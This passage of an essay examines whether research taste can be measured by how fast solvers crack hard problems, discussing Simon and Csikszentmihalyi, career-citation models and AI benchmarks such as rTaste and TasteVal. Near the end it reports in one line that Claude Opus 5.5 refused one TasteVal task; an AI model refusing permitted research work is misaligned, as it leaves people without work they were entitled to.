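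People prepare too, and some of that preparation shows taste. Bessis says the theorem he considers his second best was shockingly easy to prove, taking only a few pages once the preliminaries were right. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding definitions that made it easy to state. Timing him from the statement to the proof would leave out that work.

### Three problems and two solvers

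Even if everyone knew exactly how long each solver would need for each problem, the measure would still go wrong, because it leaves out how much the problems are worth. In an example with three problems and two solvers, one strong and one weak, a problem's difficulty is the time the weak solver needs. Each solver's score on a problem is the problem's difficulty divided by the time she needs, so the weak solver scores 1 on all three.

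| Problem | Worth | Strong solver's days | Weak solver's days | Strong solver's score | Strong solver's value per day | Weak solver's value per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 100 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| B | 1 | 10 | 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 8 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The strong solver gets the same score on A, her best choice, as on B, her worst, though A yields ten times as much per day (1.0 against 0.1). The score therefore does not reflect the largest difference her taste could make.

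The measure looks even worse when we compare the two solvers. Suppose there are plenty of similar problems. In 40 days, a weak solver who picks problems like C solves five, worth 20 in total, while a strong solver who picks problems like B solves four, worth 4 in total. The weak solver made the best choice open to her, but she scores 1 and the strong solver scores 10.

Changing the formula for combining the times wouldn't distinguish A from B, because each person takes as long on A as on B. The number of years each problem had been open, or the failure rate on each, might distinguish them if A had attracted more attempts because people thought it mattered. But the measure would then reflect other people's earlier judgments about what matters.

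A defender could say that problems like B are rare, because hard problems are usually valuable too. *Calabi-Yau at 50* gives figures for FrontierMath's open problems, which their proposers and referees graded in advance. By autumn 2026, AI systems, working with people in half the cases, had solved 6 of the 22 problems graded "moderately interesting" (27%), 2 of the 18 "solid results" (11%), 1 of the 6 "major advances" (17%) and 1 of the 3 "breakthroughs" (33%). If more valuable problems were reliably harder, the share solved should fall with each grade. Instead it falls from the first grade to the second, then rises. This is very weak evidence against the defender's claim, because only one problem was solved in each of the top two grades, but it doesn't support the claim either.

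A better reason to doubt him comes from Gwern, who points out in *Meta math* that a mathematician never runs out of puzzles, because she can always make a new one by adding rules to a solved one. Some of the new puzzles will be very hard, and most will interest only the person solving them. The famous hard problems may well be valuable on average, since people had reasons for making them famous. But a solver who chooses her own problems isn't limited to the famous ones, and there is an endless supply of hard problems like B.

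### Are solved problems the right thing to count?

The first premise is easier to defend than the others. Most people would lose interest in a kind of taste that never led to anything, though some think good taste is admirable in itself. The argument runs into trouble when it moves from "what it yields" to "solved problems".

Bessis, for example, became well known for solving a classical conjecture in his field, using one of his own definitions as what he calls a magic ingredient. He thinks the definitions were the better work. He introduced them in a paper that he never submitted to a journal, though they later appeared in a 700-page book on the subject. Under the speed-and-difficulty measure, the conjecture would account for nearly all of his score. He would get indirect credit for the definitions, but only because he used one of them to solve the conjecture himself. If someone else had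 used the definitions first, that person would have received the credit for Bessis's taste.

The value of solving one more problem also depends on how many others are being solved. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports a 2026 talk in which Terence Tao warned that proofs could go from being scarce to arriving faster than people can review them. Even if AI does much of the research, people still have to check proofs, explain them and fit them into broader theories. In a field with too many proofs to review, a well-chosen explanation of ten existing proofs might be worth more than an eleventh proof, but the measure would give the explanation no credit.

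### Repairing the measure

The obvious fix is to weight by value, so that a solver's score is the total value of the problems she solves divided by the time she takes. In the example, a strong solver scores 1.0 if she picks A, 0.8 if she picks C, and 0.1 if she picks B. A weak solver who picks C scores 0.5. These scores are sensible measures of how much each person produces.

However, the formula no longer includes difficulty. A hard problem takes longer and earns no extra credit unless it is worth more. The score also still rewards capability. When both solvers pick C, the strong solver scores higher, even though C was the best choice for the weak solver and only the second-best for the strong one.

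The biggest problem with this repair is that somebody now has to decide that A is worth 10 and B is worth 1. That is a judgment about which problems are worth solving, which the measure was supposed to replace. The original argument was that anyone could assess taste by observing difficulty and speed, but the repaired measure also requires a source of good taste to set the values.

FrontierMath gets its grades from proposers and referees, but converting them into points again requires choosing weights. If the four grades are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, a system that solves six moderately interesting problems gets 6 points and beats a system that solves one breakthrough, which gets 4. If the grades are worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 points, the system that solves the breakthrough wins by 8 to 6.

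Erdős put prices on his problems, which avoids the conversion. But *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a collection of his problems for testing AI, describes the prizes as reflecting his own view of a problem's "importance and/or difficulty". A large prize could mean that he thought the problem was very important, or only that he expected it to be very hard. The mathematician who curates the online index chose the problems for the collection, picking those that seemed most difficult and interesting. An AI system that solved all of them would show remarkable ability, but most of the taste involved would be the curator's.

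AI systems could assign the values instead. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's October results include 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI systems. The list may be good, but using it to measure an AI system's taste assumes that AI systems already have good taste. If the solver and the ranker were trained similarly, they may also make the same mistakes.

*Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (2026) tries to replace panels with counts. Its score for how non-trivial a conjecture is includes the number of known equivalent statements, strong consequences, and results that assume the conjecture. These counts seem to measure importance at least as much as difficulty. They also favour conjectures that people have studied for a long time. The Riemann hypothesis has many known consequences, whereas a conjecture from last week has almost none, however good it is.

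A defender's best option is probably to wait and see which ideas people use. Freedman suggests a shared workspace in which AI systems pass a mathematician's ideas on to anyone who could use them. The systems could then report how useful her ideas have been around the world, as a score for a tenure committee if necessary. This relies much less on opinions formed in advance, but it takes longer, favors fashionable ideas because they get used more, and still requires someone to decide what counts as a use.

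Value-weighting isn't hopelessly circular, because examiners with good taste can grade someone else's taste, just as a good pianist can judge a piano competition. But the score then depends mostly on the examiners' judgment and can't be more reliable than they are.

Another fix is to count only problems the solver chose. This excludes every benchmark with a fixed list, and most of OpenAI's October results, since the company posed the problems to the model. Few cases remain, and two solvers who choose for themselves will rarely choose the same problem, so their times are no longer comparable. They may also have had different options, since a doctoral student, for example, often chooses from a list her supervisor wrote.

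Looking only at chosen problems also hides how a solver would have done on the ones she turned down, which we need to know to grade her choice. If the strong solver picks C, she produces 0.8 a day and seems to be doing well, but A would have given her 1.0. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) addresses this by starting from the same decision, following each option to the end, and comparing the results. This is feasible for an AI agent on a short task, but a mathematician can't repeat the same five years with a different problem.

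The third repair is to judge over long periods, so that luck averages out. How long this takes depends on how unevenly value is spread across projects. Suppose a cautious researcher completes three projects a year, each worth 1. A bolder colleague also completes three a year, but each of hers has a 2% chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worth nothing. Her projects are worth 2 each on average, so her choices are twice as good. Yet she has about a 55% chance of producing nothing in ten years, so a department that fired the lower scorer after a decade would more likely than not fire her. Even over thirty years, she has about a 16% chance of producing nothing.

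AI systems have an advantage here because they can attempt thousands of problems at once, so luck in solving averages out within weeks. But learning what the solutions are worth still takes years, and by then developers will have replaced the model. Waiting also removes only the effect of luck. A strong solver stays strong for her whole career, so capability affects a thirty-year score as much as a one-year score.

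### Picking problems that score well

So far the solvers haven't known how they would be scored. Once they do, they have a reason to choose badly. Suppose someone else has just solved A, and our strong solver has to choose between B and C. C would produce eight times as much value per day, but she would score 10 on B and only 1.6 on C. If her job depends on the score, she should spend her ten days on B.

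Each measure of difficulty also has its own loophole. If the measure is how long a problem has been open, a researcher can search old lists for a conjecture that everyone forgot. If it is the number of failed attempts, she can pick a problem that thousands of amateurs have tried. Chollet describes a similar pattern in machine learning competitions, where the winning programs are often so specialised for the contest that nobody can use them on the real problem behind it.

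Benchmark designers face the same temptation. According to *OEIS Open*, two benchmarks of open problems include only problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as those that ask for a specific object. Most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, so they are excluded. The restriction is reasonable because someone has to check the answers. But if AI developers compete on these benchmarks, they will put more effort into problems with easily checked answers, whether or not those problems are the most valuable.

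It is much harder to say whether scoring has already distorted research. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* finds that combinatorics is by far the most common field among its open-problem records. Researchers might be choosing it for quick wins, but it also has a great many short, clearly stated problems. The paper also notes that the pattern broadly follows where mathematicians use AI most in general.

The measure is probably hardest on people who work on the biggest problems. Freedman thinks mathematicians should now concentrate on those problems, since AI is so good at tying up loose ends. He recalls the cryptographer Adi Shamir explaining that he gave up on P versus NP, the central open question of computer science, because he could find no test to distinguish working on it from doing nothing. A score based on speed and difficulty can't distinguish them either, because everyone working on a problem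 scores zero until someone solves it.

In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) propose that mathematics departments base hiring less on papers and more on talks, discussion and oral examination. Candidates would find it difficult to game an hour of questions about why they chose a problem and what they would try next. But this approach gives no objective score, and it may favour people who talk well.

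How much this matters in practice depends on how often strong solvers choose problems like B. *How to learn taste* (Young, 2026) describes an old disagreement about this in cognitive science. Herbert Simon held that people find good problems the same way they learn to play chess or solve logic puzzles. If so, excellent problem solvers should usually be good at choosing problems too, and the speed-and-difficulty measure could be a fair proxy for taste despite its faults. Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, who studied art students, thought that finding problems was distinct from solving them. If he was right, many brilliant solvers could be working on problems like B.

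## Whether choosing problems is a different ability from solving them

Herbert Simon thought that science needs no separate theory of discovery, because looking for a problem is a kind of problem solving. In *The Scientist as Problem Solver* (1987), he argues that scientists formulate problems by heuristic search, using rules of thumb to decide which possibilities to try next. On his account, doctors making diagnoses and architects designing houses do the same thing.

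His evidence came largely from computer programs he and his colleagues wrote, which started with roughly what a historical scientist had known and made the same discovery. One of them, BACON, found mathematical laws in tables of measurements. Another, KEKADA, simulated the research of Hans Krebs, who worked out how the body makes urea. When an experiment gave a result that KEKADA hadn't predicted, the program looked for an explanation, so in a modest sense it chose its own next problem.

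Simon says he found his own life's problem in much the same way. In 1935, as a student, he studied how Milwaukee ran its public playgrounds. The unit that maintained the grounds and the unit that supplied activity leaders often disagreed about how to divide the money. Economics had taught him that the last dollar spent on each should do equal good, but he saw nobody reasoning like this, and he couldn't see how anyone would weigh tidier playgrounds against better leaders. So he began to ask how people decide when they can't calculate the best option, and he was still working on it 52 years later.

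Surprise explains how Simon came across the question better than it explains why he pursued it. A trained observer notices many things that don't fit a theory, and most of them aren't worth spending a career on. Simon concedes that he hadn't worked out what KEKADA would need to make this discovery. Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi objected in 1988 that the programs also started from unrealistic conditions. A program that recovers Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's year to its distance from the Sun, starts with a table of the right numbers, whereas Kepler had to decide which numbers to compare.

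Another of Simon's examples supports his case better. In a typical book, the second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common one, the third about a third as often, and so on. Simon explained this pattern in 1954, then learned that three other people had already published closely related explanations for it or similar patterns. If four people independently took up much the same puzzle, the ability to see that it deserves an explanation can't be very rare.

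### The art students

Csikszentmihalyi called the ability to formulate problems "a faculty of a different order". He and Jacob Getzels had studied it in the 1960s by watching art students draw. Keith Sawyer, who was Csikszentmihalyi's doctoral student, describes the experiment in *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity*. The 31 students came one at a time into a studio that held 27 objects, including a bunch of grapes, a steel gearshift and a glass prism. Each student picked some objects, arranged them on an empty table and had an hour to draw them.

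About half the students settled on an arrangement quickly and spent the rest of the hour developing the drawing. The others kept handling objects, changing the arrangement and starting again, in some cases for 50 minutes. Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi called this second approach "problem finding". Judges then rated the drawings and preferred those by the problem finders. The judges did not see the artists' names, according to HKU's *Problem finding in art*.

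Five years after graduation, the researchers traced 27 of the students and asked about gallery shows, dealers and sales. The problem finders had been far more successful. Of the 11 students who had explored least, eight had given up art. HKU says that the researchers traced all 31 students, so the exact figures may be less reliable than the overall pattern. edCircuit, an education website, reports that the problem finders were still ahead after another eleven years.

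This is decent evidence that exploring before committing goes with good work. It is much weaker evidence that choosing is a separate ability, because each student drew the arrangement they had set up. Someone who explores for 50 minutes and still produces an admired drawing in the last ten can presumably draw very well. The researchers also measured how long and how widely students explored, not how good their choices were. People leave art for many reasons, including money, so eight departures out of eleven may partly reflect who cared most about art to begin with.

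Later studies found a weaker connection than the follow-up might suggest. *A Systematic Review and a Meta-Analysis of the Relationship* (Abdulla, 2016) combined forty of them and found a correlation of 0.22 between problem finding and creativity, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.32. At 0.22, problem finding accounts for about 5% of the variance in creativity. But even a very high correlation with creativity wouldn't settle the dispute, which depends on how well skill at finding problems predicts skill at solving them.

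### The same process, or the same ability?

Simon could be right that choosing and solving problems use the same process, even if Csikszentmihalyi is right that they are different abilities. Simon's own research on chess, with William Chase, shows how. Strong players remember positions from real games much better than novices do, but they lose most of that advantage when the pieces stand on random squares. Their skill depends on a large store of familiar patterns and doesn't extend far beyond them. Similarly, a scientist who has spent twenty years solving assigned problems has built up a store of patterns about solutions, but she may have had almost no practice at choosing problems, even if choosing uses the same kind of search.

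Young reaches a similar compromise. He thinks people acquire taste the way they acquire other expertise, but that they can have taste without proficiency, as an insightful critic might, or proficiency without taste, as a skilled journeyman might.

Thomas Kwa, who works on measuring AI capabilities, has suggested that coding ability and research taste may be two ends of one spectrum running from small tasks to large ones, which is closer to Simon's view. A programmer deciding which function to check first would then be making the same kind of judgment as a director deciding what her laboratory should do for five years, only on a smaller scale. If so, AI systems might acquire taste simply by becoming reliable at longer and longer tasks.

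But a person may be better at some parts of a spectrum of tasks than at others. Running distances form a spectrum too, and the best sprinters don't win marathons. Feedback also comes much sooner on small decisions, as Nanda pointed out, so training could improve judgment about those long before it improves judgment about large ones.

Some evidence suggests that a system can find research questions without being able to answer any of them. Mao (2026), in *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery*, calls recognising a productive question "a distinct capability" and built a system to find such questions about the atmospheres of planets around other stars. The system collects claims from published papers and looks for claims that conflict or conclusions that depend on a single dataset. It used evidence from before 2021 to produce ten questions, which Mao then checked against papers published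 from 2021 to 2026. Later researchers had answered two, made partial progress on seven and posed the remaining one without resolving it.

Ten questions is a small sample, and a question about a famous planet will probably attract some later work whoever asks it. A human reviewer also did part of the choosing, accepting only one of the 16 strongest apparent conflicts as a real contradiction. The language model that worded the questions and helped rank them had presumably learned from later papers in training. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) addresses this last problem by testing a version with no language model. That version still found questions that later research took up, and it was better than a language model alone at finding questions that researchers later resolved. Adding a language model to word the questions roughly doubled the number resolved.

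So at least one kind of question finding doesn't require general problem-solving ability, though it is a limited kind because the program depends on scientists having already published conflicting claims. AI systems that can solve problems also aren't consistently weak at choosing them. Hall and Myers found that models' study designs impressed graders more than their questions did, whereas *IdeaTaste* finds that AI agents share much of a research community's sense of which directions to pursue but seldom arrive at the approaches it goes on to use.

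Even if choosing problems and solving them are distinct abilities in an expert, people may need to solve problems to learn how to choose them. *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy* (2026) raises the possibility that scientists who hand their problem solving to AI will lose the expertise they need to find problems. A graduate student who has never struggled through a calculation may have little idea which calculations are likely to succeed.

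### Why a person's output can't settle it

It is hard to tell from a scientist's career how well she chooses problems. Suppose the value of her work is the average worth of the problems she chooses multiplied by the number she solves. A scientist who solves four problems worth 5 each and one who solves two worth 10 each have both produced 20. If either doubles her total next year, the total alone won't show whether she chose better problems or worked faster.

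Grading each problem's worth would help in this example, but it isn't always possible to separate that worth from the researcher's work on the problem. When a paper attracts hundreds of citations, the researcher may have picked a promising topic, or done such good work on an ordinary one that people now think it was promising.

This ambiguity appears in the best-known statistical model of scientific careers, which Roberta Sinatra and colleagues published in 2016 and fitted to data on nearly 2,900 physicists. The model treats the number of citations a paper receives within ten years as Q × p, where Q is constant throughout a scientist's career and p varies by project. Because every scientist draws p from the same distribution, Sinatra and colleagues treat it as luck.

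In the data, a scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to be any of her papers, from first to last. If she publishes 50, each has a 2% chance of being the most cited. The model accounts for this surprising pattern because a constant Q and random luck would produce it.

The data can't show that all physicists are equally good at picking projects, though the model, read literally, implies it by having them all draw from the same distribution. Suppose one physicist picks projects with twice the usual potential and carries them out in an average way, while another picks average projects and gets twice as much as usual out of each. Their papers will have the same pattern of citations, and both physicists will have a Q of 2. Q therefore includes any steady skill at choosing, along with technical ability, a famous employer and everything else that helps a scientist year after year. Luck,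 in the model, is only the part of a paper's success that doesn't differ systematically between people.

The constancy of Q is more informative, because Q should rise if physicists keep getting better at choosing problems for decades, unless something else declines at about the same rate. Olah and Nanda both expect taste to develop slowly with experience. Perhaps most physicists stop improving early because the feedback is so poor. But the sample includes only people with careers of at least twenty years, so it leaves out anyone who chose badly and left. Senior physicists also often put their names on projects that their students chose.

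### The best problem depends on who will solve it

Even with a perfect record of who chose what, we couldn't say which of two people has better taste without specifying who will do the work. In the earlier example with three problems, A was the best choice for the strong solver and C for the weak one, so someone who always recommended A would have perfect taste for the strong solver but poor taste for the weak one.

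Mao's ranking of questions gives two questions about planets the same score for scientific priority, 8.13. One concerns winds on HD 189733 b, where one measurement gives about 8 kilometres per second and another about 1.7. The other is whether uneven conditions along the boundary between day and night on WASP-12b distort measurements of its water. Mao scores feasibility separately, and the WASP-12b question scores higher, 9.1 to 6.9, because an archive already holds 2,643 Hubble spectra of the planet. The wind question may need simultaneous observations that nobody has made. A doctoral student with a laptop should choose the WASP-12b question, while a group with plenty of telescope time might do better to choose the wind question.

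Mao keeps the two scores apart, which is helpful, but whoever chooses a problem still has to combine them, and the right combination depends on the solver. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) calls problem selection "categorically different" from problem solving, yet lists practical tractability and resource constraints among the things a selector has to weigh. Both depend partly on the solver. Someone who has never tried to solve such problems will probably judge their tractability badly, so the difference may be less categorical than the paper suggests.

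The way a problem is stated also affects how long it takes to solve. Simon and his colleagues gave people disguised versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The versions had the same legal moves and the same solution, but people took up to sixteen times as long on some as on others. Someone who chooses a problem and states it well can therefore save the solver a lot of time, and it isn't obvious whether to credit that to choosing the problem or to solving it.

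People who direct AI agents also choose problems for a solver that keeps changing, so taste that was good for the old agents can get worse just because the agents changed. A manager who learned last year what her agents could finish may now pass over problems that the new ones would solve in a day.

### Pairing every chooser with every solver

Researchers could separate choosing from solving by having several people each choose a problem, then having several solvers each attempt all of the problems. If one person's problem led to better results no matter who worked on it, the difference would come from that person's choice. Solving ability would show up as one solver getting better results than the others across all the problems.

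The table gives two imaginary sets of results for two choosers, Xenia and Yusuf, measured by value produced per month.

| | Strong solver | Weak solver |
|---|---|---|
| **Steady advantage** | | |
| Xenia's problems | 8 | 4 |
| Yusuf's problems | 4 | 2 |
| **Advantage depends on the solver** | | |
| Xenia's problems | 8 | 1 |
| Yusuf's problems | 4 | 2 |

In the upper half, Xenia's problems yield twice as much as Yusuf's with either solver, so one could fairly say that she has twice his taste. The comparison has to use ratios. Subtracting gives her a lead of 4 with the strong solver and 2 with the weak one, which wrongly suggests that her advantage depends on the solver.

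In the lower half, who chooses better does depend on the solver, which statisticians call an interaction. Xenia chooses better for the strong solver and Yusuf for the weak one. Averaging across solvers doesn't resolve this, because the result depends on which solvers the researchers happened to recruit. With one solver of each kind, Xenia averages 4.5 and Yusuf 3. With one strong solver and nine weak ones, Xenia averages 1.7 and Yusuf 2.2.

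An interaction would be less damaging if Xenia were ahead with both solvers but by different amounts. She would still be the better chooser, and only the size of her lead would be in doubt. It would also help to run the experiment twice and tell the choosers who the solver is only in the second run. If Xenia switches to easier problems when told the solver is weak, and does as well as Yusuf, the interaction came from missing information. If she still picks problems that only a strong solver could finish, her taste is less general than it looked.

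Researchers could also look for whether people choose problems better for themselves than for others. A mathematician who is brilliant at geometry might pick excellent problems for geometers and poor ones for everybody else. Her career would make her taste look superb, but she might choose badly for a team of algebraists, or for AI agents with strengths unlike hers.

The same design would fairly test the dispute between Simon and Csikszentmihalyi if everyone took both roles, so that each person had one score for choosing problems and another for solving them. If the two scores were strongly correlated, it would make little practical difference whether choosing and solving are distinct. Csikszentmihalyi would be right that the abilities differ if the scores were almost unrelated, whether or not the same process underlies both.

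Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi could have done this by asking each student to draw all 31 arrangements, which would have taken 31 hours per student. But the problem finders kept changing their minds while they drew, and giving them finished arrangements would have cut that part of the choosing short. Scientists, too, often discover what their problem is halfway through working on it.

Research projects also take far longer than drawings. If ten scientists each chose a project and all ten scientists carried out every project, the 100 attempts would take 50 years of work at six months each. Nobody could repeat a project without remembering the first attempt, either. AI agents are much better suited to the experiment because they work quickly and can start each attempt with no memory of earlier ones.

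*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) comes close to the full design. Six AI models read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments for each paper, once working alone and once as a team of copies. Two executor models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, carried out the proposals without knowing which model had made them. AI auditors judged about three in five of the four larger models' proposals sound, valuable and new, compared with about one in five of the two smaller models' proposals. Because the same two executors carried out all the proposals, differences in the proposing models' programming ability can't explain this gap.

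One of the smaller models, GPT-6 Luna, proposed sound experiments as often as GPT-6.1 Sol did, but its results bore clearly on the hypothesis only 38% of the time, compared with 74% for Sol. Someone who checked only whether the experiments worked would have missed this difference. Still, larger models are usually better at solving problems too, so Simon and Kwa would expect their lead over the smaller ones.

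The differences among the larger models are harder to explain by general ability. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed two thirds of the experiments that AI reviewers judged non-obvious and more than a check on the original paper. Their share of such experiments was 48 percentage points higher than Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5's share. But the reviewers recommended a larger follow-up study more often for the two Claude models' experiments. These differences look more like different styles of choosing experiments than different levels of one ability, although no human judged any of the results.

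Kanke's experiment can't reveal an interaction between the model that chooses an experiment and the model that carries it out, because all of a model's proposals on a given paper went to one executor. The executors did differ, with auditors finding 18% of the experiments carried out by Opus 5.5 unsound, against 3% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Filling in the missing combinations, with six models working alone as choosers and all six as executors, would take 1,260 runs for 210 proposals. Five experiments cost about $15 to propose and carry out, so this would cost only about $4,000 before auditing, if the other executors were no more expensive.

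In a 2026 position paper, Yilin Huang argued for measuring taste separately from the ability to solve problems. Jaffe and Sherburn, who cite Huang for their definition of research taste, do this by giving every chooser the same AI programmer. This is enough to rank choosers working with that programmer, but Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that a different programmer could change the results. Laboratories would need to know how much, since they replace their AI programmers every few months.

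## Taste as getting more from each experiment

A researcher with good experimental taste should need fewer experiments than others to get the same result. *On the Possibility of a Tastularity* takes this idea to its limit, where someone with enough taste wouldn't need to run any experiments because she could infer all she needed from existing ones.

In October 2026, Jaffe and Sherburn turned the idea into TasteVal, the most developed speed-based test of taste so far. By their definition, a researcher who matches an expert's result with half the expert's computing time has twice the expert's experimental taste. The best AI model they tested scored 2.3 times as high as the best human experts, but its finished work was only 14% better than the experts'.

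### The tasks and the rules

Jaffe and Sherburn built eight tasks from problems in AI development, such as choosing training text, predicting which answers people will prefer, and making a model resist malicious prompts. They keep the tasks secret so that nobody can train a model on them, but they published the instructions for one they left out of the benchmark. In that task, the researcher gets about 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of raw web pages in nine languages, including cookie notices and spam, and picks 500 million of them to train a small language model. Her score is the trained model's average error in predicting clean text it hasn't seen. Every language counts equally, though the pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu.

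A sensible first experiment is to give each language an equal share of about 55 million tokens and filter nothing. The model then trains on the whole Zulu collection more than four times, and it may learn little from the later passes. The researcher could test that next by giving Zulu a smaller share, or she could keep Zulu's share the same and remove the spam. Each experiment uses computing time, so whichever she runs first leaves less for later ones.

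The researcher, whether a person or an AI model, only describes each experiment in words. An AI programmer that all researchers share, called the Coder and running on Claude Opus 4.8, carries out the experiment and reports the results. It isn't told whether the researcher is a person or a model. The Coder may not fill important gaps in a description or suggest what to try next, and two other AI systems check the messages in each direction. Researchers therefore can't rely on the Coder to improve vague ideas.

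Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100, a chip (GPU) that AI developers use for training, within an overall limit of 120 hours. Only the hours when the chip is working count towards the 40, so thinking and reading don't use any up. The researcher runs one experiment at a time. A score of 2 therefore means getting a result in half the time on the same chip. It doesn't mean that half as many chips would be enough, because someone who runs several experiments at once has fewer chances to learn from one before designing the next.

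Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts for the human baseline, all of whom had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field first, and barred them from using AI to design experiments or interpret the results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. The comparison is demanding because a model's average over six attempts is measured against the best of about three human attempts.

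The experts had to get used to an unfamiliar way of working. The checking system rejected 5.6 of their experiments per attempt, compared with about 0.5 for Claude Opus 5.5, the highest-scoring model. Most of the experts' rejections were for descriptions that were too vague. Rejected experiments used no GPU time, and the experts' rejection rate was 69% lower in the last ten GPU hours than in the first ten. So the rejections probably took up the experts' time and tried their patience more than they lowered their scores.

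### Two scores for the same run

The compute multiplier compares how much computing two researchers need to reach the same score, S:

compute multiplier = expert's GPU hours to reach S ÷ model's GPU hours to reach S

S is the lower of the two final scores, because the weaker researcher never reached the higher one. The weaker researcher counts as having needed all 40 hours to reach S. If a model passes an expert's final score after 17.4 hours, the model's multiplier is 40 ÷ 17.4, or about 2.3. If the expert instead passes the model's final score after 10 hours, the model's multiplier is 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25.

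The performance multiplier ignores time and compares only the final results. Zero on its scale is a deliberately weak "naive" submission, which Jaffe and Sherburn made for each task:

performance multiplier = (model's final score − naive score) ÷ (expert's final score − naive score)

In the language task, suppose the naive submission has an error of 4.00, the expert gets it down to 3.50 and the model gets it down to 3.43. The model has reduced the error by 0.57 and the expert has reduced it by 0.50, so the model's performance multiplier is 0.57 / 0.50 = 1.14.

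Jaffe and Sherburn combine the eight tasks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes the eighth root. A model that needs half the expert's computing on one task and twice as much on another then correctly averages 1, equal to the expert, whereas an ordinary average of 2 and 0.5 would be 1.25. For the performance multiplier, a single zero would make the overall score zero, so a task on which all of a model's attempts fail counts as 0.01.

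Jaffe and Sherburn compare the oldest models with GPT-4 and the newest with Claude Opus 5.0, then convert the results into multipliers relative to the experts. Direct comparison with the experts would work badly for models far above or below them, because a very weak model may never reach even the expert's first score, and the comparison ignores how far a very strong one goes beyond the expert's last. If a new model needs half the computing of the Opus 5.0 runs, and those need two thirds of the computing the experts need, the new model's multiplier is 2 × 1.5, or 3. The conversion assumes that the ratio between two reference researchers stays the same at every score, which can't be exactly right. The 2.3 for Opus 5.5 comes from this kind of conversion, so it doesn't mean that Opus 5.5 passed the experts' final score after 17.4 hours on every task.

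The table gives results for some of the 20 models that Jaffe and Sherburn tested, at the highest reasoning settings they used for each.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 0.69–2.33 | 1.11 |
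| Best experts | 1.00 | | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16–0.54 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06–0.21 | 0.53 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01–0.08 | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the standard set-up whose whole interval lies above 1. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude between them. Opus 5.5 refused one of the tasks, but scoring every researcher on the other seven hardly changes the result, giving Opus 5.5 a multiplier of 2.25. It also cost less, averaging $282 per attempt compared with $9,123 for an expert.

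### Why speed and quality diverge

The compute multiplier doubled about every 14.0 months until December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2, and has doubled about every 3.0 months since (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0), so a single growth rate fits it poorly. The performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no statistically significant acceleration. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose about eightfold, while the performance multiplier rose by 63%.

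These numbers come from the same runs and are consistent. Results usually get harder to improve as a project goes on, so a large saving in time can go with a small gain in quality. Suppose an expert's score rises by 0.1 every time she doubles her GPU hours, from 0.8 after 10 hours to 0.9 after 20 and 1.0 after 40. A model that gets twice as much out of every GPU hour will reach 1.0 after 20 hours instead of 40, so its compute multiplier is 2. After 40 hours it will score 1.1 instead of 1.0, so its performance multiplier is 1.1.

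With a curve like that, steady progress in quality would look like accelerating progress in speed. Suppose new models' final scores double every 14.6 months, from 0.25 to 0.5 and then from 0.5 to 1.0. The expert needs about six times as much compute to reach 0.5 as to reach 0.25, but 32 times as much to reach 1.0 as to reach 0.5. The compute multiplier therefore doubles every 5.8 months in the first period and every 2.9 months in the second.

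This might explain some of the jump in December 2025, but it is hard to say how much. Real curves vary from task to task, and the calculation is different for old models because they are compared with GPT-4. Jaffe and Sherburn redid the analysis in many ways, including comparing all the models directly with the experts, and the typical doubling time since the jump stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months, so the trend probably doesn't depend on one choice in the calculation. But every version converts quality into hours, so the shape of the curves could affect all of them. The test may also have missed a small acceleration in quality, since the most likely date for one was again the release of GPT-5.2.

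Whatever the explanation, a laboratory that can get an expert's result in 17 hours of computing instead of 40 can use the other 23 for something else. But this saving doesn't show that the models' judgment suddenly began to improve five times as fast.

The two multipliers can also rank the same models' taste differently. Suppose a quick model matches the expert's final score after 10 hours and then gets stuck, while a persistent model needs 32 hours to match it but finishes with a score of 1.5. TasteVal's headline number, the compute multiplier measured directly against the expert, is 4 for the quick model and 1.25 for the persistent one. A laboratory that needs many routine improvements should probably use the quick model, but one that wants a result nobody has achieved before should prefer the persistent one.

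The newest models start quickly and can also improve late in a run. Fable 5.1 improved its chosen submission's score after the 30th GPU hour in 43% of its runs, compared with 21% for GPT-5. The results also depend little on the length of the budget. Opus 5.5 scores between 2.0 and 2.4 if Jaffe and Sherburn stop everyone at any point from 10 to 40 hours. These results don't show what would happen in a project lasting months, where an expert has time to give up on one approach and develop another.

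### What a high multiplier measures

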